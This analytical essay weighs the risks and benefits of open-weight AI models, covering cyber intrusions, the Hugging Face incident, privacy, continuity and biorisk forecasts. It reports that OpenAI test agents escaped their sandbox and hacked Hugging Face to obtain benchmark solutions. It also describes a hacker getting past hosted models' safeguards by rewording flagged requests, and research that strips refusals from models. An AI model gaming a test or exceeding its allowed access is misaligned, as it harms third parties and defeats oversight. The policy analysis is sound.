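Local use is also harder to discover. A provider that bans an attacker's account knows which model the attacker was using, but investigators usually learn about a local model only if they examine the attacker's machine. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, told Infosecurity Magazine (*How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*) that China's open-weight models were "running well beyond anyone's oversight". We can therefore infer little about the true number of cases from the small number confirmed.

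Attackers also want hosted models. Google's incident responders dealt with criminals who broke into cloud accounts to use the companies' AI subscriptions, in the worst cases running up a million dollars in charges. Underground shops resell this access, along with jailbroken models, for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At those prices, the 1.4 billion tokens in the Vapor Panda intrusion would cost between $140 and $35,000. Attackers would have little reason to steal access if free models were always good enough for them, though someone who already has a stolen key may use it just because it is convenient.

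### More attacks of the same kind

These campaigns mostly used old techniques. The Cairn attackers relied on weak passwords, misconfigured cloud storage and flaws that already had fixes. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of targets but not the sophistication of the attacks, and that patching and better control of accounts still work. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist of Google likewise describes attackers pursuing "known, unfixed issues" much faster and on a larger scale.

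This partly helps the skeptics, since defenders do not need new inventions to stop most of these attacks. It also suggests that Saxe's argument missed how little time attackers had, though he may be right that they had enough flaws to use. One operator could work on only a few victims at a time, and most organisations were safe because no attacker had got round to them. Once a model can do the routine work, the same operator can attack 19 organisations in two weeks. The CyberWire describes another case from September, in which a criminal used AI agents to build and launch, in under six hours, a campaign that stole thousands of passwords.

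The Cairn attackers used GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 when both were behind the frontier, so past-frontier models were good enough for them. This is consistent with the argument for low marginal risk only if the attackers would have done about as well with something else. That is quite plausible for a state-backed espionage group, but less so for a criminal with little money.

Google's analysts found that automated attack frameworks currently give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. This gives defenders who monitor their networks an advantage, but Google expects it to shrink as the models improve. On November 13, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August. Ten days later, *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reported that agents directed by Cairn had gone beyond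 old flaws and weak passwords, exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging application after a day of failed attempts to break in.

### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

In early October, Lambert wrote that Anthropic had presented Mythos as something close to a weapon, but that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little seemed to have changed in the month or more since its weights became public. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected incidents to accelerate, but no sudden jump in danger. He thought the evidence would soon disprove warnings that open weights would cause unprecedented harm.

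On October 30, after Black October, Lambert reconsidered. He still stood by most of what he had written but was nervous about it. He now thought "fine" was a poor word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software. The word suited people who already expected a difficult few years with AI, he thought, but understated the problem to everyone else. He gave more credit to people in AI safety who had calmly predicted instability, and stressed that a working exploit is only one step toward doing harm.

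Some of Lambert's critics replied that nobody had claimed an open Mythos would be a true disaster. Lambert found that Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had used almost those words in April about the model reaching criminals or hostile states. Mowshowitz had predicted chaos because attackers would have new flaws to use in nearly all software, which Lambert thought was more reasonable. Lambert said the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital services, but conceded that this could change.

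Lambert's prediction was hard to test in early October because reports of attacks take time to appear. The Cairn intrusions took place in August and September, and Unit 42 published its findings on November 12. Lambert was probably correct when he wrote that there was little public evidence of harm, but attackers had already used open-weight models weaker than GLM-5.3 to break into ten organisations.

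The events of October do not refute him either. The most disruptive event, the PHP flaws, came from hosted and in-house models, and most of the disruption came from defending against the flaws. According to published accounts, nobody had a working exploit until August, so if Mythos had been open in April, it might not have produced one. But an open Mythos would certainly have removed the months in which Glasswing partners could work with less competition from attackers. How much those months were worth depends on how many of the flaws the partners found had fixes that owners installed.

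### The slow part

By October, finding flaws and writing fixes had become much faster, but getting the fixes onto other people's machines had not. Mowshowitz quotes an analysis of 7.2 million leading PHP sites, in which 46.1% of those that revealed their version were running one that no longer received regular updates. PHP's maintainers normally fix only the four newest branches. This time volunteers such as the programmer Ondřej Surý helped adapt the fix for some older ones, but the oldest installations got nothing. The Internet Archive was able to use Claude to write fixes for its own old versions because it had staff who could check them overnight.

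Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the process for making the PHP fixes was too slow and manual for the number of flaws to come. He suggested that governments might have to monitor infrastructure across the internet, and perhaps repair other people's servers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, no longer expected that defenders could "just patch all the bugs" and wanted a different model of defence. OpenAI sells AI for security work, and Sundararajan warns that AI firms could profit from both the threat and the protection. Jason Clinton, a security engineer at Anthropic, advised security chiefs to ask their boards for help with the basics, and expected the bad period to last about 18 months.

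Defenders can install fixes faster by checking them less. In November, Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, began letting some customers install security patches written by AI agents before its own engineers had finished reviewing them. This may be a good trade for a website under attack, but a hospital cannot so easily risk a faulty update shutting down its equipment. That same month, SonicWall told owners of its oldest supported firewalls, the Gen 6 models, to stop using them at the edge of their networks and buy replacements immediately.

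## What local models do for defence, privacy and continuity

An estimate of marginal risk should also count the harm that a released model prevents. Suppose a release causes 100 extra successful intrusions a year but helps defenders prevent 30 others. The net increase is 70. Some benefits, such as a lawyer being able to use AI on confidential files, do not reduce harm in this sense and have to be weighed separately.

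Benefits need a baseline just as harms do. If defenders could have cut short 25 of those 30 intrusions with a hosted model, the release accounts for only 5 of them, and the net increase is 95. Skeptics who say that criminals would have jailbroken a hosted model anyway should also ask whether defenders would have used a hosted model.

### Defence: the Hugging Face intrusion

The most discussed defensive use of an open-weight model followed a July 2026 test in which OpenAI measured its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with their refusals reduced. OpenAI (2026) explains that the models used a previously unknown flaw to escape the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions, and broke in to get them.

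Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions the attackers took over four and a half days, according to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, collected passwords and access tokens, and moved to other internal systems. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking benchmarks.

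Investigators needed to know which of those thousands of actions had done damage. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it first sent the logs to commercial frontier models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work".

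The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers to rebuild the sequence of events, list the stolen credentials, separate real damage from decoys and decipher most of the attackers' encrypted code. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, an account of a panel held by the security training organisation, says it took about a day instead of three or four.

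Accounts differ on how much the model contributed beyond that. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* quotes Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, as saying that GLM-5.2 let the company contain the attack very quickly. The company's disclosure credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis. A separate monitoring system, which also used a language model, had raised the alarm. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists the AI-assisted timeline among the things that worked, alongside replacing credentials in bulk and rebuilding servers from clean copies, neither of which needs a language model. The investigators could have done the analysis by hand, so the model's clearest contribution was saving a few days in an emergency.

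Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew the much broader lesson that attackers ignore guardrails, defenders need the same abilities, and open source is the fastest way to give those abilities to everyone (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so Delangue has an interest in this conclusion.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the lesson is overstated. The Next Web reports his argument that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Hugging Face had machine-learning engineers and its own computing hardware, but few hospitals could set up GLM-5.2 during an attack.

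Attackers' later use of the same model supports him. In August and September, they used GLM-5.2 in thirteen of the Cairn operations. Hugging Face's investigation is still a benefit, but it is one case and has to be weighed against those intrusions. The company drew a narrower conclusion than its chief executive. It said the incident was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines.

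### Would trusted access have worked as well?

Providers run trusted-access programmes, in which they relax safeguards for security staff whose identity and work they have checked. Whether such a programme would have helped Hugging Face depends mostly on when the company applied.

Anthropic's programme in mid-July covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the company aimed to decide applications within two business days. If Hugging Face had applied on Monday, July 13, the day the intrusion ended, it could have expected an answer by Wednesday, while GLM-5.2 needed only hours for the analysis. Anthropic still blocked approved users' requests involving ransomware or large-scale data theft, and it warned that their legitimate work might also be blocked.

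By October the programme had become more useful but slower to join. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives a target of seven business days for a decision, so the target date for the same application would have been July 22. Approved defenders could use Mythos 5.1 for work such as incident response and malware analysis, so a company that had applied well before an attack would now have a much stronger model than GLM-5.2 for its investigation.

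OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own programme only after the incident. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of the post-mortem and former chief of research at SANS, objects to relying on such arrangements at all. He wrote for the SANS Institute that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is."

Approval in advance would probably have given Hugging Face most of the help it got from GLM-5.2, although Lee is right about an application made during an attack. Hosted access has two other limits. Some defenders will never qualify, because Anthropic considers the legal environment an organisation works in and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic also normally requires approved users to let it keep their data. Hugging Face would have had to send a provider the attackers' files, including any of its own credentials in them, although it could have replaced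 the credentials first.

### Privacy: what leaves the machine

When someone uses a hosted model, the provider's servers receive the question, any attached files and the earlier parts of the conversation needed for the answer. If the model works as an agent, the servers also receive what its tools return, such as the contents of a folder or an inbox. The provider knows which account sent the request and when. How long it keeps this data depends on the contract and the law.

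With a local model, the user's data doesn't have to leave the computer. A doctor could summarise a patient's letters on a laptop with its internet connection switched off.

In 2025 Tien Yin Wong of Tsinghua University and colleagues wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* that at least 300 hospitals in China had begun using DeepSeek's models, often on the hospitals' own networks. They warned that local hosting makes each hospital responsible for security, and that many hospitals lack adequate protection.

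The Hugging Face intrusion shows why that warning matters. The company withheld credentials from outside AI providers, but attackers had already stolen those credentials from its own servers. Local processing protects data from the provider and from anyone who breaks into the provider or obtains its records through a court, but not from someone who has broken into the machine that holds the data.

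Data can also leak in more ordinary ways. If a local model searches the web, the search engine receives the query, which may contain a patient's name or the subject of a legal case. Many chat programs save conversations to disk, and an automatic backup may copy them to a cloud service. Some programs also send usage reports to their makers. Users can turn most of this off, but many won't know they need to.

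Hosted services can narrow the privacy gap with local models by contract. Some offer zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store requests after answering them. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations use cloud storage they control to hold the data it needs for detecting misuse. Under either arrangement the text still reaches someone else's servers, so the customer has to trust the provider's promise. A large hospital can negotiate the terms and check that the provider follows them, but a lawyer or journalist working alone mostly has to accept the terms offered.

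The same privacy protects people who intend harm. The offenders whom the Internet Watch Foundation observed preferred local image generators because no provider kept records. A developer cannot give the doctor this protection without also giving it to such offenders.

### Continuity: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, customers lost access to Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for about 18 days after the Trump administration used export controls to block their distribution. The administration had received reports of a jailbreak of Fable's cyber safeguards.

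The reasons for the ban remained unclear while it was in force. One week in, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* listed what outsiders didn't know. Amazon had supposedly found the jailbreak, but it might not have been severe, or even a jailbreak. The government might have acted out of concern for national security, dislike of Anthropic, or both. Anthropic had also reportedly expanded Project Glasswing without the government's permission.

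Customers had no good way to plan. In late June, a forecast cited in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #4*, on his blog thezvi, gave a 60% chance that access would return by July 1. He calls the episode a fiasco and says it cost the US National Security Agency its access to Mythos and made allies doubt whether they could rely on American AI. Mowshowitz is a critic, but the government that imposed the ban is very unlikely to have meant to cut off its own agency.

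Nobody can withdraw, reprice or change a model that is already on someone's disk. By contrast, Anthropic rewrote the terms of its verification programme between July and October, and it reserves the right to narrow or withdraw any approval.

The value of a local model as a backup is easy to overstate. An 18-day outage is about 5% of a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a local model does 80% as much useful work for a company as the best hosted one. In a year with such an outage, the company would get about 95% of a full year's work from the hosted model alone, 80% from the local model alone, and 99% from the hosted model with the local one in reserve. The backup therefore adds about 4 percentage points. It would matter far more to a hospital department that cannot stop for 18 days, or to a user whose country might lose access permanently.

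A second hosted provider could fill the same gap, unless both fail at once. That was a real possibility in June, because the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Older hosted models could still have covered much of the work.

Critics object to this permanence. A failure of Fable's safeguards reportedly caused the suspension. Because Anthropic hosted the model, the government could stop its use while the company dealt with the problem. Had Fable been open-weight, the government could have stopped new official downloads, but every existing copy would have kept working with the same weakness. If the jailbreak was serious, being able to act was worth an 18-day interruption. If it was trivial, customers lost access for no good reason, and a local copy would have spared them. Evidence that the ban was a mistake strengthens the case for keeping local models in reserve,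 but it doesn't show that governments will never need to withdraw a model.

### Safety research and public models

Some AI safety research is impossible without a model's weights. Outside researchers can see a hosted model's answers, but with an open model they can also examine and change the calculations that produce them.

Research on refusals is a good example of work that needs access to a model's weights. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusal depended largely on a single direction in each model's internal activity, meaning one pattern among the numbers it computes. Erasing that pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The finding helped explain why refusal training is so fragile, and hobbyists also used it to strip refusals from models. Experiments on tamper-resistant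 training and filtered data need weights too, because researchers have to attack a model's safeguards directly to learn whether they hold.

Özcan and colleagues count research among the main benefits of open weights. But developers can give outsiders deeper access without a public release, as OpenAI did when it had the research groups METR and Redwood Research assess how its models behaved during the Hugging Face incident. This works even for the most capable models, whose weights outsiders can't get, but the company decides who takes part and on what terms. Researchers can also answer many questions about how models work by using older models whose weights are already public. A new release helps mainly when the model's abilities or training differ from those of earlier models.

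A government worried about continuity can also pay for a model of its own. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Unlike most open-weight developers, they published the training data and methods as well as the weights, so others can check what went into the model. At 4 bits per weight, the smaller version takes up a little over 4 GB and fits on an ordinary laptop. The larger one needs about 38 GB and a high-end machine.

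Apertus was well behind the frontier when it came out, which limits both its usefulness and its danger. It suits the low-risk argument better than GLM-5.2 does, because it gives a Swiss office a model that no foreign company or government can switch off, while giving an attacker little that older models did not already provide. But a country that wanted its public model to match the best commercial ones would face the same risks as other open-weight developers.

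### Which benefits need a model at home

Most of these benefits come from open weights in general. Only some require a model small enough for one person's computer.

| Benefit | Is a laptop-class model enough? | Could a hosted service match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating an intrusion | Untested; Hugging Face used a model that needs a server | Mostly, if the defender gets approval in advance |
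| Confidential work by one person | Yes, for tasks that small models do well | Only if the person trusts the provider |
| Confidential work by a hospital or ministry | Sometimes; a shared server can run a better model | Partly, through a strict contract |
| Working without an internet connection | Yes | No |
| Insurance against withdrawal or changed terms | Yes, with some loss of quality | Partly, through a second provider |
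| Research on how models work | Yes, for many questions | Partly, for researchers the company selects |

The gap in the first row matters for home computers. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a small organisation could analyse an attack like this with Qwen3.6 27B, which fits on a gaming card. The reply, that four linked desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2, did not answer the question. Until someone tests smaller models on real attack logs, the Hugging Face case is evidence for open models on servers but only weak evidence for models on laptops.

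Laptop-class models have the clearest advantage for people who need privacy or work offline. Privacy and offline use do not depend much on having the newest model. If a developer decides not to publish its next model, someone who already summarises confidential letters with an older local one keeps that privacy and misses only the improvement in quality.

Defence depends more than privacy or continuity on the release of stronger weights, because an old model may miss what an attacker with a newer one does. But a hosted service can offer defenders a better model if it has approved them in time. The strongest defensive argument for publishing a particular new model is that it would help people no provider will approve, and nobody has counted how many of them have the hardware and skill to use it.

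## What experts forecast and where they disagree

No known epidemic has started with a weapon that AI helped to make, so researchers can't estimate how likely one is from past cases and have asked specialists for probabilities instead. These forecasts rest on judgement and are weaker evidence than a laboratory trial, but they cover every step from someone's intention to mass deaths, which no trial can.

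### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

In the largest survey of this kind, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*). FRI then asked how their answers would change if AI models passed certain tests, and if companies and governments took certain precautions. A news report on Wish Pittsburgh dates the survey to between December 2024 and February 2025.

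Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. FRI recruited them from leading molecular biology laboratories, a professional research consortium, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops may worry more about AI's biosecurity risks than the average biologist does. The superforecasters, whom FRI chose for their record on geopolitical questions, gave similar answers, so how FRI recruited the experts probably doesn't explain the whole result.

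The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. If AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median rose to 1.5%, or one every 67 years. The question covered only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, so the 1.2-percentage-point increase means at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year.

In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case, but at 0.4% if society adopted two sets of safeguards, which would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. The first set would require frontier models to stay hosted and add measures against jailbreaks. Under the second, major economies would legally require DNA companies to screen their customers and orders.

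The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the 0.4% only for both sets of measures together, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from keeping models hosted. Someone who thinks DNA screening provides most of the benefit could accept all of these forecasts and still support open weights. The scenario also assumed much wider screening than exists today.

### What the forecasts are worth

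The experts were badly wrong on one forecast that researchers could check. The median respondent expected models to match the virologists after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended.

The 1.5% forecast doesn't necessarily mean that the risk has been 1.5% since models reached this level, because it probably includes the effect of later and better models. The question asked respondents to imagine that models had reached this level by early 2026, years before most of them expected it. Anyone who took this seriously would also have expected faster progress in everything else by 2028. The test is also an imperfect sign of danger. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* points out that the test doesn't measure hazardousness as such, and that all the techniques it covers are standard methods with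 beneficial uses.

In a later FRI survey, the people whom Parry and colleagues asked to predict the Boston laboratory trial also forecast the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median was still 0.3%, although o3 had passed the virology test by then. When 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The two surveys asked different groups, and the later one also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, but its answers suggest that passing the virology test did not by itself convince specialists that the risk had risen fivefold.

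Forecasts also varied widely around the median. In the second survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The spread narrowed considerably after people saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, which may be partly because they learned from the evidence and partly because they didn't want to stand out.

Ten years without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence of which estimate was right. The chance of that happening is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and still 86% if it is 1.5%.

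Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how they would estimate the risk if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Forecasters evidently regard laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles, since a fivefold increase in the success rate only roughly doubled their estimate.

### A small chance of many deaths

In mid-2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. One writer on AI safety then guessed that open-weight models with this capability would raise the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year, compared with a world where only well-protected hosted models had it. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, so an increase of 0.1 points means about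 30,000 expected deaths a year. The writer's own estimate was around 100,000, with great uncertainty. It is presumably higher because the guessed increase is above 0.1 points and because the estimate allows for deadlier pandemics or a wave of imitators.

This kind of argument is against the premise that materials and tacit knowledge are the bottleneck, but it is consistent with most attackers failing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups per decade make a serious attempt at a contagious weapon, each with a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, and that AI raises this to five attempts with a 0.3% chance each. More than 99% of attempts still fail, and most decades still pass without such a pandemic. Yet the yearly chance of one rises from 0.02% to 0.15%. That increase of 0.13 percentage points means about 39,000 more expected deaths a year if each pandemic kills 30 million people.

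The history of failed programmes can't settle the question alone. It shows that a typical attempt kills few people, but the expected number of deaths depends almost entirely on the rare attempt that kills many. If 999 attempts kill nobody and one kills 30 million, the median death toll is zero and the average is 30,000.

A skeptic can reply that the answer depends on small probabilities that nobody has measured. If an amateur's real chance is one in a million instead of three in a thousand, expected deaths fall by a factor of 3,000. Terrorists also seem to rarely look for the method that would kill the most people. Similar arithmetic could justify restricting textbooks or published virology papers, so it is useful only when the analyst compares a model with what people already have.

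In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) tries to make such assumptions explicit. He considers only lone attackers or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. His model multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would not stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow.

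Most of the change comes from the second of those numbers. Righetti counts about 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and estimates that about 1% of them could make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory. In his main scenario AI raises this to 11%, so the number of capable graduates rises from 200,000 to 2.2 million. He also assumes that AI helps with planning and that the rate at which graduates try doubles, to a still tiny 0.06 per million a year.

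On these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median estimates rise less, from 0.1% to 0.6% for the yearly chance and from 2,000 to 8,000 for expected deaths. All the ranges are very wide. For example, Righetti's 90% interval for the higher-risk scenario runs from 0.15% to 13% a year.

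The estimate of how often people try is probably the weakest, because such attempts are so rare. If the rate were ten times lower, the risk would be too. The scenario also describes future systems. The Boston trial found no gain in the completion rate, even with a simpler virus than influenza, and a gain of ten percentage points would probably have shown up.

Righetti did not compare open and hosted models. An open release would be responsible for roughly 9,000 of the 12,000 extra deaths if hosted safeguards would stop three-quarters of the people whom AI could help, and for about 3,000 if they would stop only a quarter. So even for biology, the estimate depends on how far people can misuse hosted models anyway.

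These estimates are not fully independent, because Righetti co-wrote the 2025 survey, and its lead author, Bridget Williams of FRI, helped with his review and co-wrote the follow-up. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded in December 2024 that the available scientific evidence did not support the popular concerns about AI and biology. This is consistent with a 0.3% forecast, because experts may assign a small probability to something even when they have no direct evidence for it.

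### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, urging business leaders to patch faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access and rehearse for breaches. The agencies expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. They put more weight on the slowness of defenders than the low-risk argument does, but also thought defenders could gain from using AI.

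Reuters, in CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns*, described the statement as light on detail and mostly a repeat of basic advice. It also reported that the US cyber defence agency had taken the more concrete step of cutting the time government officials have to deal with serious flaws to three days. The Five Eyes agencies have nothing to sell, but they risk more blame for failing to warn than for warning too early.

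Their statement doesn't mention open-weight models. Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, made that link in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). He read the statement as an admission that governments can no longer keep offensive AI abilities away from criminals. He called trying to do so "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer.

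His main example was a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with help from the hosted models Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker wrote vague requests, told the models the work was authorised, and let them fill in the technical steps. Across more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker got what he wanted by rewording the request.

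Uren accepts the premise that people can misuse hosted models anyway, and the case is strong evidence for it. He rejects the premise that the worst abilities stay at the frontier, saying that the hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs locally, but he reports no test of this. Unlike the low-risk argument, he concludes that the danger is serious. He also thinks restrictions are pointless, so he argues that governments should focus on securing systems.

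### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter in favour of open weights, followed the release of Kimi K3, a cheap Chinese model that came close to the best American models. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter first appeared with 25 signatories. By 2 August it had 235, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

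The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to attackers', and that open weights let many teams find and fix flaws. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in a few companies' hands. They concede that nobody can recall released weights. Their case is about cybersecurity and rests mainly on the premises about defenders and offsetting benefits. They do not discuss biological weapons, where the expected-deaths argument is strongest.

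Many signatories of the letter would profit from open models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run them, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out servers. Mowshowitz says in *AI #179 Part 2* (thezvi) that these companies want to commoditise their complements, meaning they want the products customers buy alongside theirs to become cheap. He is a harsh critic of the letter, but the incentive is real. It is harder to explain this way why Google and OpenAI signed, because they mostly sell hosted models. Mowshowitz thinks signing had no downside for them and kept them on the popular side.

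In his reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei accepted several of the benefits. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights, and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He instead wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against companies that distil American models on an industrial scale, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

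He disagreed most clearly about biology. He feared that sufficiently capable models might quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic-level viruses, whereas defending against such a virus would take years even in the best case. His example was the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. This contradicts the premise that defenders adapt first and casts doubt on the premise about materials. He gave no probability, and thought testing should settle the question before release.

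Anthropic also has a stake. It sells hosted models, was valued at $965 billion in May and was preparing to go public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A critic quoted by The Next Web said that open weights compete with the company's "corporate economic strategy". Amodei answered that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, and that this had never been his aim. But limits on chips and distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal technique but accept legal action against unlawful copying.

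The dispute over distillation also matters for the adaptation window. Amodei thinks distillation brings Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. In September, NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026) announced a joint advisory with the FBI and the US cyber defence agency accusing China-based companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation to keep up, a successful crackdown would lengthen the open-weight lag without a ban on open weights.

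### Alexander's case for waiting

Many supporters of open weights suspected the AI safety community of wanting a ban. The blogger Scott Alexander, a member of that community, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he is neutral. He expects open weights to prove unsustainable eventually, but would rather let events show this than spend political effort on a ban now.

Alexander accepts that defenders have time and that weapons are hard to make, and he thinks the frontier will stay about six months ahead of open models. The median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times more effective. Someone would then kill a few people with AI's help, and governments would panic and act long before anyone could destroy whole towns. He calls this first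 small disaster a foreshock.

Alexander himself raises the best objection to his argument, which is that attacks are so rare and AI improves so quickly that no one may attempt one between the small improvement and the large one. If serious attempts occur once a decade on average and the interval lasts two years, the chance that nobody tries in that time is about 82%. If AI made attempts five times as common, it would fall to 37%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, and thinks that hacking alone would be enough to alarm governments.

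Second, a ban after the foreshock would stop new releases but leave existing copies in use. If the model that helped with the small attack could also help with a larger one, the ban would come too late to stop its use. His plan works only if every model already public is much less dangerous than the one the ban prevents.

His essay shows no commercial stake, but he is open about having a political one. He thinks safety advocates would lose a fight over open weights and should save their influence for the risk of a superintelligent AI taking over. He also sees some merit in the other side's argument that, if AI becomes central to life, open weights could let people own it instead of depending on a few corporations for access.

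### Facts and priorities

Experts disagree more about what defenders can do during the open-weight lag than about how long it lasts. Alexander puts the lag at about six months, Amodei says the Chinese frontier is no more than a few months behind, and Epoch AI has measured a lag of four months. That may be enough time to patch a browser that updates itself, but it is not enough to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

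Uplift is a bigger factual dispute, and further trials could narrow it. If a large trial showed that today's downloadable models had no effect on people with biology degrees, Righetti's main scenario would look much less likely. If it showed a gain of ten percentage points, anyone whose argument relies on tacit knowledge would have to explain why the other obstacles were enough to keep the risk low.

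Even then, people who agreed on the numbers could reach different conclusions. If Righetti's central estimate is right and hosted safeguards would stop three-quarters of the people whom AI could help, an open release would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by about 0.64 percentage points, or about 6% over ten years. One person might point out that the release would still most likely not cause an epidemic, while another might think a 6% chance of millions of deaths is unacceptable for any commercial product.

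The writer who estimated 100,000 expected deaths a year put their cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion, and doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of releasing the weights would be as large. But the writer decided not to campaign against releasing such models, because outside researchers could use them to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which the writer put at about 30%. A reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with ones of 8 to 32 billion weights. If so, laptop-class models provide much of the research benefit. They also reach dangerous levels of capability later than large models do. Filtering biology out of the training data would be cheaper for a small model than for a large one, and would lose the developer fewer customers.
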